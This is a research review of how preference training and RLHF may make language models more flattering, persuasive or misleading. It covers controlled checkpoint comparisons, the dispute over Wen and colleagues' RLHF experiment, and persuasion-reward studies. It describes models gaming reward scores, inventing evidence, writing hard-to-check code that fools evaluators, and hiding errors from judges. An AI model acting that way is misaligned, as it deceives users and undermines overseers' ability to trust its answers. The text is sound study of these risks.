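The experiments show that a rise in flattery after a preference stage is not good evidence that human approval caused it, because a recipe without any human judgements can also produce a rise. Human approval may still be a cause. The experiments cover only models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and one form of flattery, so the mechanism may matter less elsewhere.

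### How the wording of a test changes the answer

Parikh's study gives a third view of the same training step, using 20 decisions that have no correct answer, such as what to name a cat or which job to take. Parikh compared how often a model said yes to a neutral question ("Is Luna the better choice?"), a confident request for agreement ("Luna is the better choice, right?"), a tentative one ending in "maybe?", and a neutral question asked after the user said they had chosen Luna.

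In OLMo 3 7B, adding "right?" changed agreement by −3 points after SFT and +3 after DPO, with wide intervals around both figures. Saying that the user had settled on an option raised agreement by 13 points after SFT and 18 after DPO, a difference also too small to be sure of. So DPO had no clear effect on the model's agreement about cats and jobs, even though it more than doubled how often the model gave way on facts. In the larger OLMo 3.1 32B, however, the effect of saying that the user had settled on an option rose from 19 points after SFT to 42 after DPO.

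Among the four open models, no base model agreed detectably more with "maybe?" than with "right?", but every final version did, by 10 to 28 points, so some part of post-training produced the gap. In OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3, the gap was already present after SFT, before any preference data was used.

Parikh's survey of 106 finished models also shows that a sycophancy score can depend on the neutral question used as a baseline. When that question was "Is Luna the better choice?", models said yes 48% of the time, and adding "right?" lowered agreement by 7 points on average. When it was "Should I go with Luna?", they said yes 71% of the time, and the corresponding request lowered agreement by 17 points. A training stage that makes a model more likely to say yes to neutral questions could change its score in much the same way. Two checkpoints may therefore have different scores because their baselines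 differ, so researchers should report the raw agreement rates as well as the difference between them.

### Forking from one checkpoint

The label swap in Blank and colleagues' experiment was informative because both runs started from the same SFT checkpoint and used the same material. A study of human approval needs the same structure. Researchers would copy one SFT checkpoint several times and train each copy with a different reward, keeping the prompts, the algorithm and the amount of training as similar as possible. Starting from the same checkpoint would make the trained copies comparable, as random assignment does for groups of users.

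Suppose researchers do this with the tram question and measure each arm's influence against the shared control conversation. The table gives invented results.

| Training after the shared SFT checkpoint | Influence (points) | User-feedback arm minus this arm |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (the SFT checkpoint itself) | 4 | 6 |
| More SFT, for the same length of training | 4 | 6 |
| Reinforcement learning with a random reward | 5 | 5 |
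| Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers | 7 | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning with feedback from raters | 8 | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning with feedback from users | 10 | – |

Influence grew by 6 points over the SFT checkpoint in the user-feedback arm. It also grew by 1 point in the random-reward arm, where nobody's approval played a part. To attribute the growth, researchers subtract one from the other:

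growth(arm) = influence(arm) − influence(SFT)

effect of the reward = growth(feedback) − growth(control)

= [influence(feedback) − influence(SFT)] − [influence(control) − influence(SFT)]

= influence(feedback) − influence(control)

The SFT score cancels, so the effect of the user-feedback reward relative to a random one is 10 − 5 = 5 points. Users assigned to the SFT checkpoint don't make this estimate more precise either, so a study concerned only with this effect could leave them out.

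The SFT arm is still useful because the change in influence since SFT can differ from the effect of rewarding approval. Suppose the SFT and user-feedback checkpoints both score 4, and the random-reward checkpoint scores 1. Influence didn't grow, but the reward for approval raised the score by 3 points relative to the control, because reinforcement learning without it would have reduced influence. A company deciding whether its new model is riskier than the old one needs the comparison with SFT, while someone asking whether the reward favours influence needs the comparison with the control.

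### Choosing the control

Each row in the table corresponds to a different claim, and researchers should decide which one they want to make before choosing a control.

Researchers can test whether any further training would have had the same effect by giving the SFT checkpoint more SFT. Blank and colleagues ran a version of this test, fine-tuning OLMo 3's SFT checkpoint on the preferred answers alone. Flattery rose less than half as much as it had with DPO, so training on new text explained some of the increase under DPO, and the contrast between preferred and rejected answers explained more.

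Comparing an arm trained on approval with one trained on correctness can show what approval adds beyond learning to be right. Wen and colleagues included a correctness condition in their experiment with human evaluators. Both arms should train on the same questions, which need answers that someone can check. Ideally, the user arrives with an opinion that may be wrong. If the correctness arm trains on mathematics and the approval arm on personal advice, any difference between them could come from the data rather than the reward.

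The comparison between users and raters tests whether it matters that the person being influenced is also the judge. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it does, because people tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs, and someone whose prompt contains a misconception necessarily shares it, whereas a separate rater may not. They did not test this conjecture. In a clean test, researchers would collect conversations with the SFT checkpoint, record each user's rating, and have a separate rater judge the same conversations. They would then train one reward model on the users' ratings and another on an equal number of raters' ratings, so that the two arms differed only in who judged.

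Researchers outside a model's developer can already rerun its post-training. *WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, started from released OLMo 3 7B checkpoints and reran all three post-training stages with the public datasets. The DPO run used eight GPUs, and the reinforcement learning run lasted 450 steps. Collecting enough ratings from real users will probably be harder than the computing.

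### Whether a random reward is inert

A random reward seems like the ideal placebo. The model writes answers, the computer tosses a coin to decide whether to reward each one, and an update makes the rewarded answers more probable. Since the reward doesn't depend on what an answer contains, the effects of the updates should cancel out over time.

A model can improve after training even when its rewards are random. The best-known demonstration is *Spurious Rewards* by Shao and colleagues (2025). According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 mathematics problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeats the experiment and also finds that Qwen2.5-Math-7B clearly improves, while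 a Llama model benefits little or gets worse.

Researchers disagree about the reason. One explanation is clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how far one update can change the probability of a token. Clipping may bias random updates towards what the model already tends to do, which for this Qwen model includes reasoning in the style of code. Others think the bias is too small to have such an effect. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes clipped training under random rewards as mainly changing how varied the model's outputs are.

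Contamination is another possible explanation. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, so it had probably seen many of them in pretraining. Training with random rewards may have helped it use what it had memorised. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also suggests that the prompt format suited the base model poorly and made its starting score too low, in which case part of the gain came only from the model getting used to the format.

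*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds evidence from OLMo 2, one of the families that had seemed unresponsive. It trained two checkpoints on the same answers with the same random rewards, and one changed more than the other. The result also depended on the information in the prompt. The paper proposes that a prompt can elicit useful behaviour the model is already capable of, and that some of the random updates then reinforce this behaviour.

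All of these experiments measured mathematical performance, and nobody seems to have tested whether random rewards change a model's influence on people. But if an SFT checkpoint already flatters users in most conversations, training it with random rewards could make flattery even more common, and the model would become more influential without any reward for approval.

A random-reward arm is still a useful control, because the user-feedback arm may drift in the same way, and subtracting the random arm's result then removes that drift. The subtraction isn't exact, since a strong reward may override the drift instead of adding to it. Studies therefore need to report the random arm's growth over the SFT checkpoint, and a study that finds substantial growth there should not describe the random reward as neutral. Shuffling the real approval scores among the answers to each prompt would also help.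 The control's rewards would then have the same size and spread as the feedback arm's, but no information about which answer people liked. The effect varies so much between model families that a pilot on one family is weak evidence about another.

### Matching the distance travelled

Models trained for the same number of steps can change by different amounts. Rewards for approval push a model in a consistent direction, whereas the updates from random rewards mostly cancel out. After 1,000 steps, the feedback-trained model may therefore be much further from the SFT checkpoint than the random-reward model, and some of its extra influence could come simply from having changed more.

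The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is also what developers normally use to penalise drift during reinforcement learning. To estimate it, researchers sample answers from the trained model and compare how probable each one is under the two models:

KL = average of [log P(answer, trained model) − log P(answer, SFT model)]

Suppose a model only ever agrees or disagrees, and training raises its rate of agreement from 50% to 80%. The KL divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 with natural logarithms. It would also be 0.19 if training had lowered agreement to 20%. KL suits this purpose because it measures how far a model has moved but not in which direction, so two arms can be equally far from the start and have quite different effects on users.

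To match the arms, researchers save checkpoints throughout each run and compare those with similar KL, measured on the same prompts. KL adds up over the tokens in an answer, so an arm whose answers have become longer can have a higher KL for that reason alone. Researchers should therefore report answer length alongside KL.

Matching the arms on KL can also remove part of the effect being studied. If flattery easily wins approval, the reward may move the feedback arm further from its starting point, and that extra distance is part of the reward's effect. Comparing the arms after equal training shows what each reward does in practice, while comparing them at equal KL shows whether approval produces more influence for the same amount of change. If the arms differ only after equal training, the reward probably worked by moving the model further.

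### Testing several checkpoints within one run

Checkpoints saved at several points in the feedback run also allow a dose-response test. Users talk to these checkpoints, and if the reward causes influence, later checkpoints should generally influence users more.

Shapira and colleagues' theory predicts the shape of such a curve for agreement. They consider an idealised model that maximises reward subject to a KL penalty, with β standing for the strength of optimisation (a higher β means a weaker penalty). If every answer that agrees with the user scores higher than every answer that corrects them by the same gap, their result reduces to:

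odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(β × gap)

If agreeing with a false belief scored higher than correcting it by 1, a model that initially agreed 30% of the time would agree 54% of the time at β = 1 and 76% at β = 2. If correcting scored higher by the same margin, agreement would fall to 14% at β = 1. A model that initially agreed only 1% of the time would still agree less than 3% of the time at β = 1, even if agreeing scored higher by 1. An SFT checkpoint that almost never flatters may therefore give a flat curve even with a biased reward.

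They also measured the reward gap in practice by generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt in a set containing false beliefs, then scoring them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. They then selected more strongly for reward, without any training, by sampling N answers from an SFT model and keeping the one with the highest score. As N grew, agreement rose on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others. An average over all prompts would have obscured these opposite changes, so it makes sense to measure the reward gap for each subject and predict where influence should rise before users see the checkpoints.

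The effect need not grow steadily with more optimisation. Shapira and colleagues show that rare answers with extreme scores can dominate when optimisation is strong, so a reward that discourages agreement under weak optimisation may encourage it under strong optimisation. Comparing several checkpoints from across the run can reveal such a reversal, which comparing only the first and last would miss.

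A model may also become more capable, more fluent or more long-winded during training, so a rising curve alone doesn't show that rewarding approval caused the change. The control arm needs a curve as well, and the evidence for the reward's effect is a widening gap between the two. Han and colleagues instead varied the strength of the reward, using three weights on the predicted Love reaction, and kept the length of training the same. This avoids confusing a stronger reward with more training, but each weight needs its own run. Checkpoints from a single run take less compute, but even a smooth curve through ten of them describes only one training run.

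## Human evaluators before and after RLHF: the closest experiment and the dispute over it

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) is still the closest experiment to the proposed study. Unlike scripted tests of flattery, it involved people. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators to judge answers from the same model before and after RLHF, and the evaluators accepted far more of the later checkpoint's wrong answers. However, three other researchers examined the code and found that the reading model had mostly trained on questions it could not have answered. Nobody has overturned the measurements, but they now support a narrower claim than the one in the title.

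### What the training rewarded

Wen and colleagues distinguish correctness (whether an answer is right), human approval (whether a person with limited time accepts it) and the training reward (an automatic score that stands in for approval). If the score has the same biases as people, such as favoring a confident tone, approval may rise with the score while correctness does not change.

However, a model can score well without winning people's approval. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier summarising model that got high automatic scores for summaries people could barely read. Their experiment therefore tests whether what a model learns from an automatic score also works on people who took no part in its training.

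The reading task used QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Wen and colleagues reduced each question's four options to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose an option and argue for it. In the programming task, the model wrote Python programs to solve problems from a collection called APPS. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's unit tests, which run the program on particular inputs and check the output. Each problem had 34 tests on average.

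The reading model was Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on 531 example answers with arguments. The programming model was DeepSeek-Coder-7B, fine-tuned on 2,148 correct programs. Wen and colleagues then trained these SFT checkpoints with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, using one of three training rewards:

- The task-specific reward, for reading, came from a reward model trained on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY questions.
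- The general reward, also for reading, came from a reward model trained on 38,716 choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two models and pick the better one.
- The programming reward went to any program that passed the two easiest unit tests for its problem.

Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they used a reward based on two tests to imitate how people check code. In a pilot, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at r = 0.59, almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63) and more strongly than true correctness correlated with them (0.49). The reward therefore approximated human approval well, but that model's training used no actual human approval.

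### How people judged the answers

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 evaluators through the freelancing site Upwork and kept 35, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They dismissed those who did badly in a trial, particularly anyone who simply agreed with the model. For the programming task, they kept 10 of 20 students with Python experience. Evaluators had the passage in front of them when judging a reading answer, but their 3-minute limit was far too short to read all of it. They had 10 minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests.

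Wen and colleagues drew 250 questions from each dataset and had evaluators judge both checkpoints' answers. No evaluator saw the same question twice or knew which checkpoint had produced an answer, and evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts. They gave their confidence that each answer was right as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and anything above 50% counted as accepting the answer.

| Measure | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
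|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, SFT to RLHF | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate, SFT to RLHF | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |
| Evaluators who made more errors after RLHF | 71% (p = 0.003) | 76% (p = 0.003) | 90% (p = 0.049) |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, people were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

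The figures in that column also contain a second effect. Suppose the reading model was right about half the time both before and after RLHF. Let x be the change in how often people accepted its right answers, and y the change for its wrong answers. Then:

change in approval = (x + y) / 2 = 6.0

change in wrong verdicts = (y − x) / 2 = 15.6

This gives y = 21.6 and x = −9.6, so people's acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 22 points and their acceptance of right answers fell by about 10. Under the general reward, the same calculation gives increases of about 17 points for wrong answers and 2 for right ones, which looks more like a general gain in persuasiveness. If the experiment had recorded only approval, the task-specific reward would have appeared the mildest of the three, although it harmed people's judgement the most.

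The false positive rate comes only from questions that both checkpoints got wrong. Without this restriction, the later checkpoint might have looked more misleading just because its remaining errors were on harder questions. The reading task had only two options, so both checkpoints must have defended the same wrong answer, and the difference in the rate came from their arguments. The programming comparison is less controlled, because two wrong programs can be wrong in different ways and to different degrees.

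Wen and colleagues chose their questions for this comparison. They took 200 questions that the checkpoints had either both answered correctly or both answered incorrectly, in balanced numbers, and added 50 on which they differed, so each false positive rate is based on roughly 100 questions. They then reweighted the results to represent the whole dataset.

The last row of the table gives a check on whether a few gullible evaluators produced the result. Wen and colleagues compared each person's error rate on the two checkpoints and tested whether the average change was zero. The programming figures are 9 people out of 10 and a p-value that just passes the usual threshold. Evaluators also hadn't become lazier. They used the full three minutes for both checkpoints on the reading task, and on programs they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

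### Why the wrong answers were more convincing

On the reading task, both checkpoints invented evidence, but the SFT checkpoint's inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. On a question about open-access academic journals, the RLHF checkpoint defended the wrong option with a made-up passage full of named economists, dates and sums of money, and the evaluator agreed because the statistics seemed to support it. The SFT checkpoint also tended to contradict itself, in one case arguing for option A and then concluding that B was correct. RLHF made the arguments more consistent, which gave evaluators fewer signs that an answer was wrong.

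After RLHF, the programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own tests instead of following the code. In one pair of wrong programs, the SFT version passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test its evaluator tried. The RLHF version passed 26.8% of the official tests and all of its evaluator's tests.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activations. Their method did little better than guessing, although a similar one had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. A detector of this kind can't yet replace the human evaluators.

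### The model trained on correctness

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues describe what is in effect a control, in which they trained each model again with true correctness as the reward. Evaluators judged these models' answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than under the original rewards. Reinforcement learning by itself therefore doesn't seem to have misled people.

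In the reading comparison, though, the two arms differed both in what the reward favoured and in whether the argument affected the reward at all. The correctness reward depended only on which option the model chose, so nothing in training improved the argument. Evaluators often found the arguments unconvincing and answered that they were unsure. A closer control would reward the argument for some quality other than persuasiveness, such as quoting the passage accurately.

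Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics and found that rewarding only correct answers produced solutions that people with limited time struggled to evaluate. A model rewarded for correctness is still a useful comparison, but that reward may also affect how well people judge its answers.

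### What the re-examination found in the code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll originally wanted to extend the experiment to feedback from AI models. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR 2026 blog track), they first reran the reading task with the general reward. At first the results matched the original ones, with the reward model's score rising during training while accuracy fell slightly. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without getting better at what the score is supposed to measure.

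Then they noticed that each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Wen and colleagues had not known that the SFT checkpoint they released already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

The likely cause was that the training code cut every story off after 482 tokens. Llama 2 can take in only 4,096 tokens, so some shortening was unavoidable, but 482 is less than an eighth of that limit. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one still had enough information to answer the question. In about 86–88% of examples, GPT-4o judged that it did not.

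By a rough calculation, the model could gain only about four percentage points in accuracy by reading the text well. If it answered correctly in the 12% of cases where the text settled the answer and guessed between the two options in the rest, it would be right 12% + 88%/2 = 56% of the time, up from about 52% at the start. The true maximum was probably somewhat higher, since part of a story can make one option likelier without settling the answer. That might also explain how training with the correctness reward improved accuracy, if that run used the same shortened stories.

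The reward model received even less information. Under both the task-specific and the general reward, its input was the question, the two options and the model's argument, without the story. Without the story, a reward model can't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one, so it can't penalise invention.

Chandna and colleagues then changed the set-up and trained again. Both the model and the reward model now received the full story. This required a model that could take in longer texts, so they replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B. They also had the model reason before giving its answer instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's prompt, which now marked whether each quotation really occurred in the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. (The training curve in their appendix runs from 36% to 70%. Since 36% is worse than guessing between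 two options, part of that rise probably came from the model learning to finish its answers in the required format.)

To separate the causes, they kept the new model and prompts but withheld the stories again, as in the original.

| Training run | Model | Story | Accuracy | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun of the original | Llama 2 7B, answer first | Cut for the model, absent for the reward model | About half, falling slightly | Yes |
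| New set-up, stories withheld | Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning first | Cut for the model, absent for the reward model | Little better than chance | No |
| New set-up, full stories | Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning first | Full for both | 49% to 72% | No |

The two lower rows differ only in access to the story, which evidently made a large difference to accuracy. The two upper rows differ in both the model and the prompts, and reward hacking disappeared between them. Chandna and colleagues write in their summary that the missing information was "entirely" responsible for the reward hacking, but their middle run contradicts this, because the information was missing there too. A fairer conclusion is that the original result was fragile and that either the newer model or the new prompts were enough to remove it, though they did not test which.

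### The limits of the re-examination

Chandna and colleagues counted a run as reward hacking if the training reward went up and accuracy went down. But Wen and colleagues' central finding was that approval rose while correctness stayed roughly level. Under Chandna and colleagues' definition, a model whose arguments became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed near chance would not count as reward hacking, even though it would mislead people.

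The re-examination measured only accuracy and reward. Nobody showed the new models' answers to human evaluators, so it can't settle whether the false positive rate went up. A model that is right 72% of the time would be better for users overall, since it makes far fewer mistakes, but its remaining wrong answers could well be more convincing than before, which would raise that rate.

It also covers only one of the three rewards. Chandna and colleagues argue that the task-specific reward must have the same flaw, which seems right, since its reward model never received the stories either. For programming, they found that 30–35% of the problem descriptions were cut short and that programs were limited to 384 tokens. A tight limit might push a model towards dense code, which would explain the unreadable programs without the model having learned to mislead evaluators. They did not retrain the programming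 model, and they write in the version posted on the forum LessWrong (2025) that they would be somewhat surprised if these problems accounted for most of that effect.

### The original authors' reply

The LessWrong version also includes a reply from the original authors, who defend the shortening as common practice in popular reinforcement learning software. They write that leading AI companies may be able to afford training on long texts, but many other developers can't.

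They say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check every answer against a long document. Earlier research on supervising AI models had taken the same approach. Chandna and colleagues had already objected that the judges in that research had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations or a debate between two models.

The reply partly justifies using a weak judge. People do approve of answers they haven't checked, and a reward trained on their approval will inherit this tendency. But the evaluators in the actual experiment had the passage, which limits the argument. The reply is a weaker justification for withholding most of the story from the model being trained. RLHF normally involves a weak judge, but developers who want a model to answer questions about a document would normally give it the document.

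Chandna and colleagues add that the paper never mentions these choices. For the reward model this is slightly unfair, because the paper's table of training data lists that model's inputs as the question, the options, and the answer with its argument. But the table also omits the passage from the inputs of the reading model, which did receive part of it, so few readers would have guessed from the table that the reward model did not see the passage.

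The two groups also disagree about whether the behaviour was "unintended". Wen and colleagues had contrasted their result, which they said arose from standard practice, with studies that prompt or train a model to deceive. Chandna and colleagues think the faults in the training make the experiment closer to those studies. Wen and colleagues reply that they never prompted, trained or explicitly rewarded the model to deceive people, and that a flawed reward doesn't make the resulting behaviour intended. They call intentionality a spectrum and stand by their claim.

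Both can be right, because an unusual set-up can produce an outcome nobody intended. For a comparison of checkpoints, it is more useful to ask how often the experiment's conditions occur elsewhere, and the critics have the better case on that question.

### What survives

Chandna and colleagues reproduced the training pattern and didn't dispute the human results, so there is still good evidence that these RLHF checkpoints led people to accept more wrong answers than the SFT checkpoints did. The arguments worked on people who had no part in the training, so the effect is more than a fault in an automatic score. Kirchner and colleagues looked for a similar carry-over to people and found it. They rewarded a model for wrong solutions that a smaller model accepted, and people became worse at judging those solutions as training went on.

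The experiment no longer supports the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, or has an effect nearly this large. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in products trained on user feedback. They doubt only that this experiment shows how strongly the incentive affects a model when paid annotators give the feedback.

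The dispute has weakened the programming result least, because the grader could run the code and most of the problem descriptions were complete. But that result came from 10 evaluators, had a p-value of 0.049, and used a training reward that contained no human approval. The general reward used for reading came closest to the approval this argument is about, because it was based on the choices visitors to Chatbot Arena make between answers to their own prompts. The reading result with that reward did not hold up when Chandna and colleagues changed the set-up.

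### Checking that the model could have been right

The dispute yields a practical rule. In simplified form, the score that the reading model could expect for an answer was:

expected score = a × P(answer is right) + b × persuasiveness of the argument

Here a is how much the reward model's score depends on whether the answer is right, and b is how much it depends on how convincing the argument sounds. If the reward model doesn't have the story, it can hardly detect correctness, so a is close to zero. If the model being trained doesn't have the story, P stays close to one half whatever it does. Either condition makes persuasiveness the main way to raise the score, and both held in the original reading experiment. The model also couldn't earn reward by admitting that it couldn't tell, since it had to pick an option and defend it.

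Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out the theory for the case in which only the judge lacks information. They assume people score what they believe happened, given what they could observe. Suppose an assistant installs software, with a success worth 10 points and a failure 0, and a person who sees no error message believes there is a 90% chance it worked. A failed installation then scores 0 if the error is visible and 9 if it is hidden, so training favours hiding it.

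Lang and colleagues prove that if a model maximises this apparent value and thereby falls short of the best achievable true value, it must make people overestimate its performance more than the best model would, give up some real value to make a good impression, or both. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what people see. The result doesn't depend on the experiment by Wen and colleagues, so the faults in that experiment don't affect it.

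Researchers comparing checkpoints can check for both gaps before training anything. They can give a strong model the exact prompts used in training, after any shortening, and see how often it answers correctly. They can also give the reward model right and wrong answers with equally good arguments and see whether the scores differ. Counting how often the SFT checkpoint picks each letter takes minutes and would have revealed the problem in the reading task.

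A fuller experiment would vary the two kinds of access separately:

| | Reward model has the story | Reward model lacks the story |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the story | Reading carefully pays | The model can be right, but mainly persuasiveness pays |
| Model has only the opening | The model must mostly guess, but inventing evidence can cost it reward | The model must mostly guess, and mainly persuasiveness pays |

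The original experiment belongs in the bottom right cell, along with one of Chandna and colleagues' two new runs. Their other run belongs in the top left. The top right is still untested in this task, and it is probably the most important cell for everyday chatbots, which often know more about a subject than the person rating them. Human evaluators would need to judge the answers from all four cells.

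Even then, the measured outcome would differ from influence on users. Wen and colleagues measured whether paid evaluators accepted a wrong answer about a story or a program, usually one they had no stake in. The evaluators gave no opinion beforehand, didn't converse with the model, and didn't answer the same question again weeks later. Ordinary users check less carefully and might accept more wrong answers, but they also ask about matters they know and care about, where they might accept fewer.

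The way an answer is presented also affects how people judge it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations (2026)*, with 25 people per condition, reports that people judged more answers correct when they could see the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. False trust was lowest when the explanation gave both the strengths and weaknesses of the answer. A false positive rate of 65% therefore depends on the time limit, page layout and one-sided argument as well as the checkpoint, and researchers can't assume it applies to conversations where users can ask follow-up questions.

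## Models trained on the reactions of real or simulated users

Unlike Wen and colleagues' evaluators, people who rate their own conversations may be reacting to how the conversation affected them. Some reactions track influence much more closely than others. A measured change in attitude is influence by definition, while tapping a heart at the end of a chat may have little to do with it. The evidence that training can make a model more influential is strongest when the reward is attitude change itself. It is weaker when the reward is approval or engagement, which companies normally use instead.

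### Rewarding a change of attitude

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that predicts how much a conversation will change someone's mind. Their three experiments had 76,977 British participants, counting repeat participants each time. Participants rated a political position before and after talking to a model instructed to argue for it. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the experiments covered 19 models and 707 positions.

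Hackenburg and colleagues used conversations from the first experiment as training data for the second. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B, to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations. Separately, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations as a reward model, which used the conversation so far to predict the change in the user's attitude. At each turn of a new conversation, the chat model wrote 12 candidate replies (20 in the third experiment), and the user saw only the one that the reward model scored highest.

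The table gives the resulting influence in points, relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

| Version of the model | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---:|---:|
| No persuasion training | 5.9 | 7.6 |
| SFT on persuasive conversations | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Reward model picks each reply | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| Both | 9.1 | 9.9 |

The reward model added an average of 2.3 points across the two models (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 2.8). SFT added 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. The small Llama was about as persuasive as the August 2024 release of GPT-4o when the reward model selected Llama's replies.

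SFT may have failed because a model that imitates a whole successful conversation also copies the parts that made no difference. The conversation may have succeeded because the participant was easy to persuade. The reward model compares possible replies to the same person at the same point in the conversation, so it probably has a better chance of identifying what works.

The extra influence came with a loss of accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check the claims in the conversations. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84). Choosing replies by predicted attitude change lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, whereas SFT raised it by 4.9.

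However, the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. The reward model also led the Llama models to make about one more checkable claim per conversation, and across the experiments, conditions with more claims tended to be more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama to use fabricated information, its claims became less accurate but it was no more persuasive (0.7 points lower, p = 0.16). Most likely, the reward favoured making more factual claims, and some of the additional claims were wrong. A reward for influence can therefore make a model less truthful even when false claims don't make it more persuasive.

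### Why this is not a comparison of training stages

In the table's first row, Hackenburg and colleagues use "Base" to mean a model without persuasion training. The "Base" Llama models had already been fine-tuned on 100,000 ordinary conversations, which makes them roughly equivalent to an SFT checkpoint. "Base" GPT-4o is the finished commercial product, including whatever feedback training OpenAI gave it. Neither is a base model in the usual sense of one that has only been pretrained, so the 5.9 and 7.6 points don't measure how influential such a model is.

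Picking the best of 12 replies leaves the chat model's weights unchanged, so it isn't reinforcement learning either. Suppose a model uses a certain persuasive tactic in 5% of its replies, and the reward model always prefers it. The selected reply will contain the tactic 46% of the time with 12 candidates (1 − 0.95¹²) and 64% of the time with 20. But if the model uses a tactic only once in 10,000 replies, picking the best of 12 would raise its frequency to only about 0.1%. Reinforcement learning could raise it further, since each update makes the model more likely to use the tactic in later replies.

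Reinforcement learning might not produce more influence, though, because with enough optimisation a model may find replies that the reward model scores as persuasive but that don't persuade people. Choosing among a dozen ordinary replies gives little opportunity for this.

Selection was also much less effective on commercial models. It made no difference on average in the second experiment (−0.1 points) and added 0.8 points in the third. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' candidate replies may be too similar for selection to matter much.

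### A positive control

This result is mainly useful to a checkpoint study as a template for a positive control, a condition in which researchers already have good reason to expect an effect. If users of the approval-trained checkpoint change their views no more than users of the random-reward checkpoint, approval may not favour influence. But the attitude scale may also have been too crude, the conversations too short, or the training too weak to change anything.

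Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by training another copy of the same SFT checkpoint with measured attitude change as its reward. If that copy becomes more influential and the approval-trained one doesn't, the null result for approval is informative. If neither does, the study has probably failed to test the question. Random and correctness rewards can't provide this check because nobody expects them to increase influence.

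A positive control also provides a comparison for the size of the effect. Suppose that in the tram study, rewarding attitude change raised influence by 5 points over the random-reward arm, and rewarding approval raised it by 1 point. Rewarding approval would then have had a fifth of the effect of rewarding attitude change directly. That fraction is easier to interpret than the 1-point increase alone, because the size of the increase depends on how firmly people hold their views about trams.

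The control has to resemble the approval-trained checkpoint, which would have no instructions to persuade, unlike every persuading model in the experiments. A better control would reward the model when participants moved towards a position chosen in advance but never mention that position in the prompt, so that the model had to learn to persuade without being instructed to. Participants would need to consent to this and be told afterwards what the model had been trained to do. The weak results on commercial models are a reason to try the control on a small scale first, since the procedure that worked on Llama might have no effect on a heavily trained checkpoint.

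### Two releases of GPT-4o

One comparison in the third experiment looks more like the proposed study. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the August 2024 and March 2025 releases of GPT-4o, which they describe as equal in scale and different only in post-training. Without the reward model, the August release moved participants by 8.6 points and the March release by 11.8. Across all the conditions tested, the March release was ahead by 3.5 points (p < 0.001), slightly more than the 3.2 points they would expect from training a model with 100 times as much computing power.

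So a developer can change a model's influence considerably without building a larger model. It is unknown whether approval contributed to this change. Hackenburg and colleagues call commercial post-training opaque, and the later release could have had new example answers, new rewards or both.

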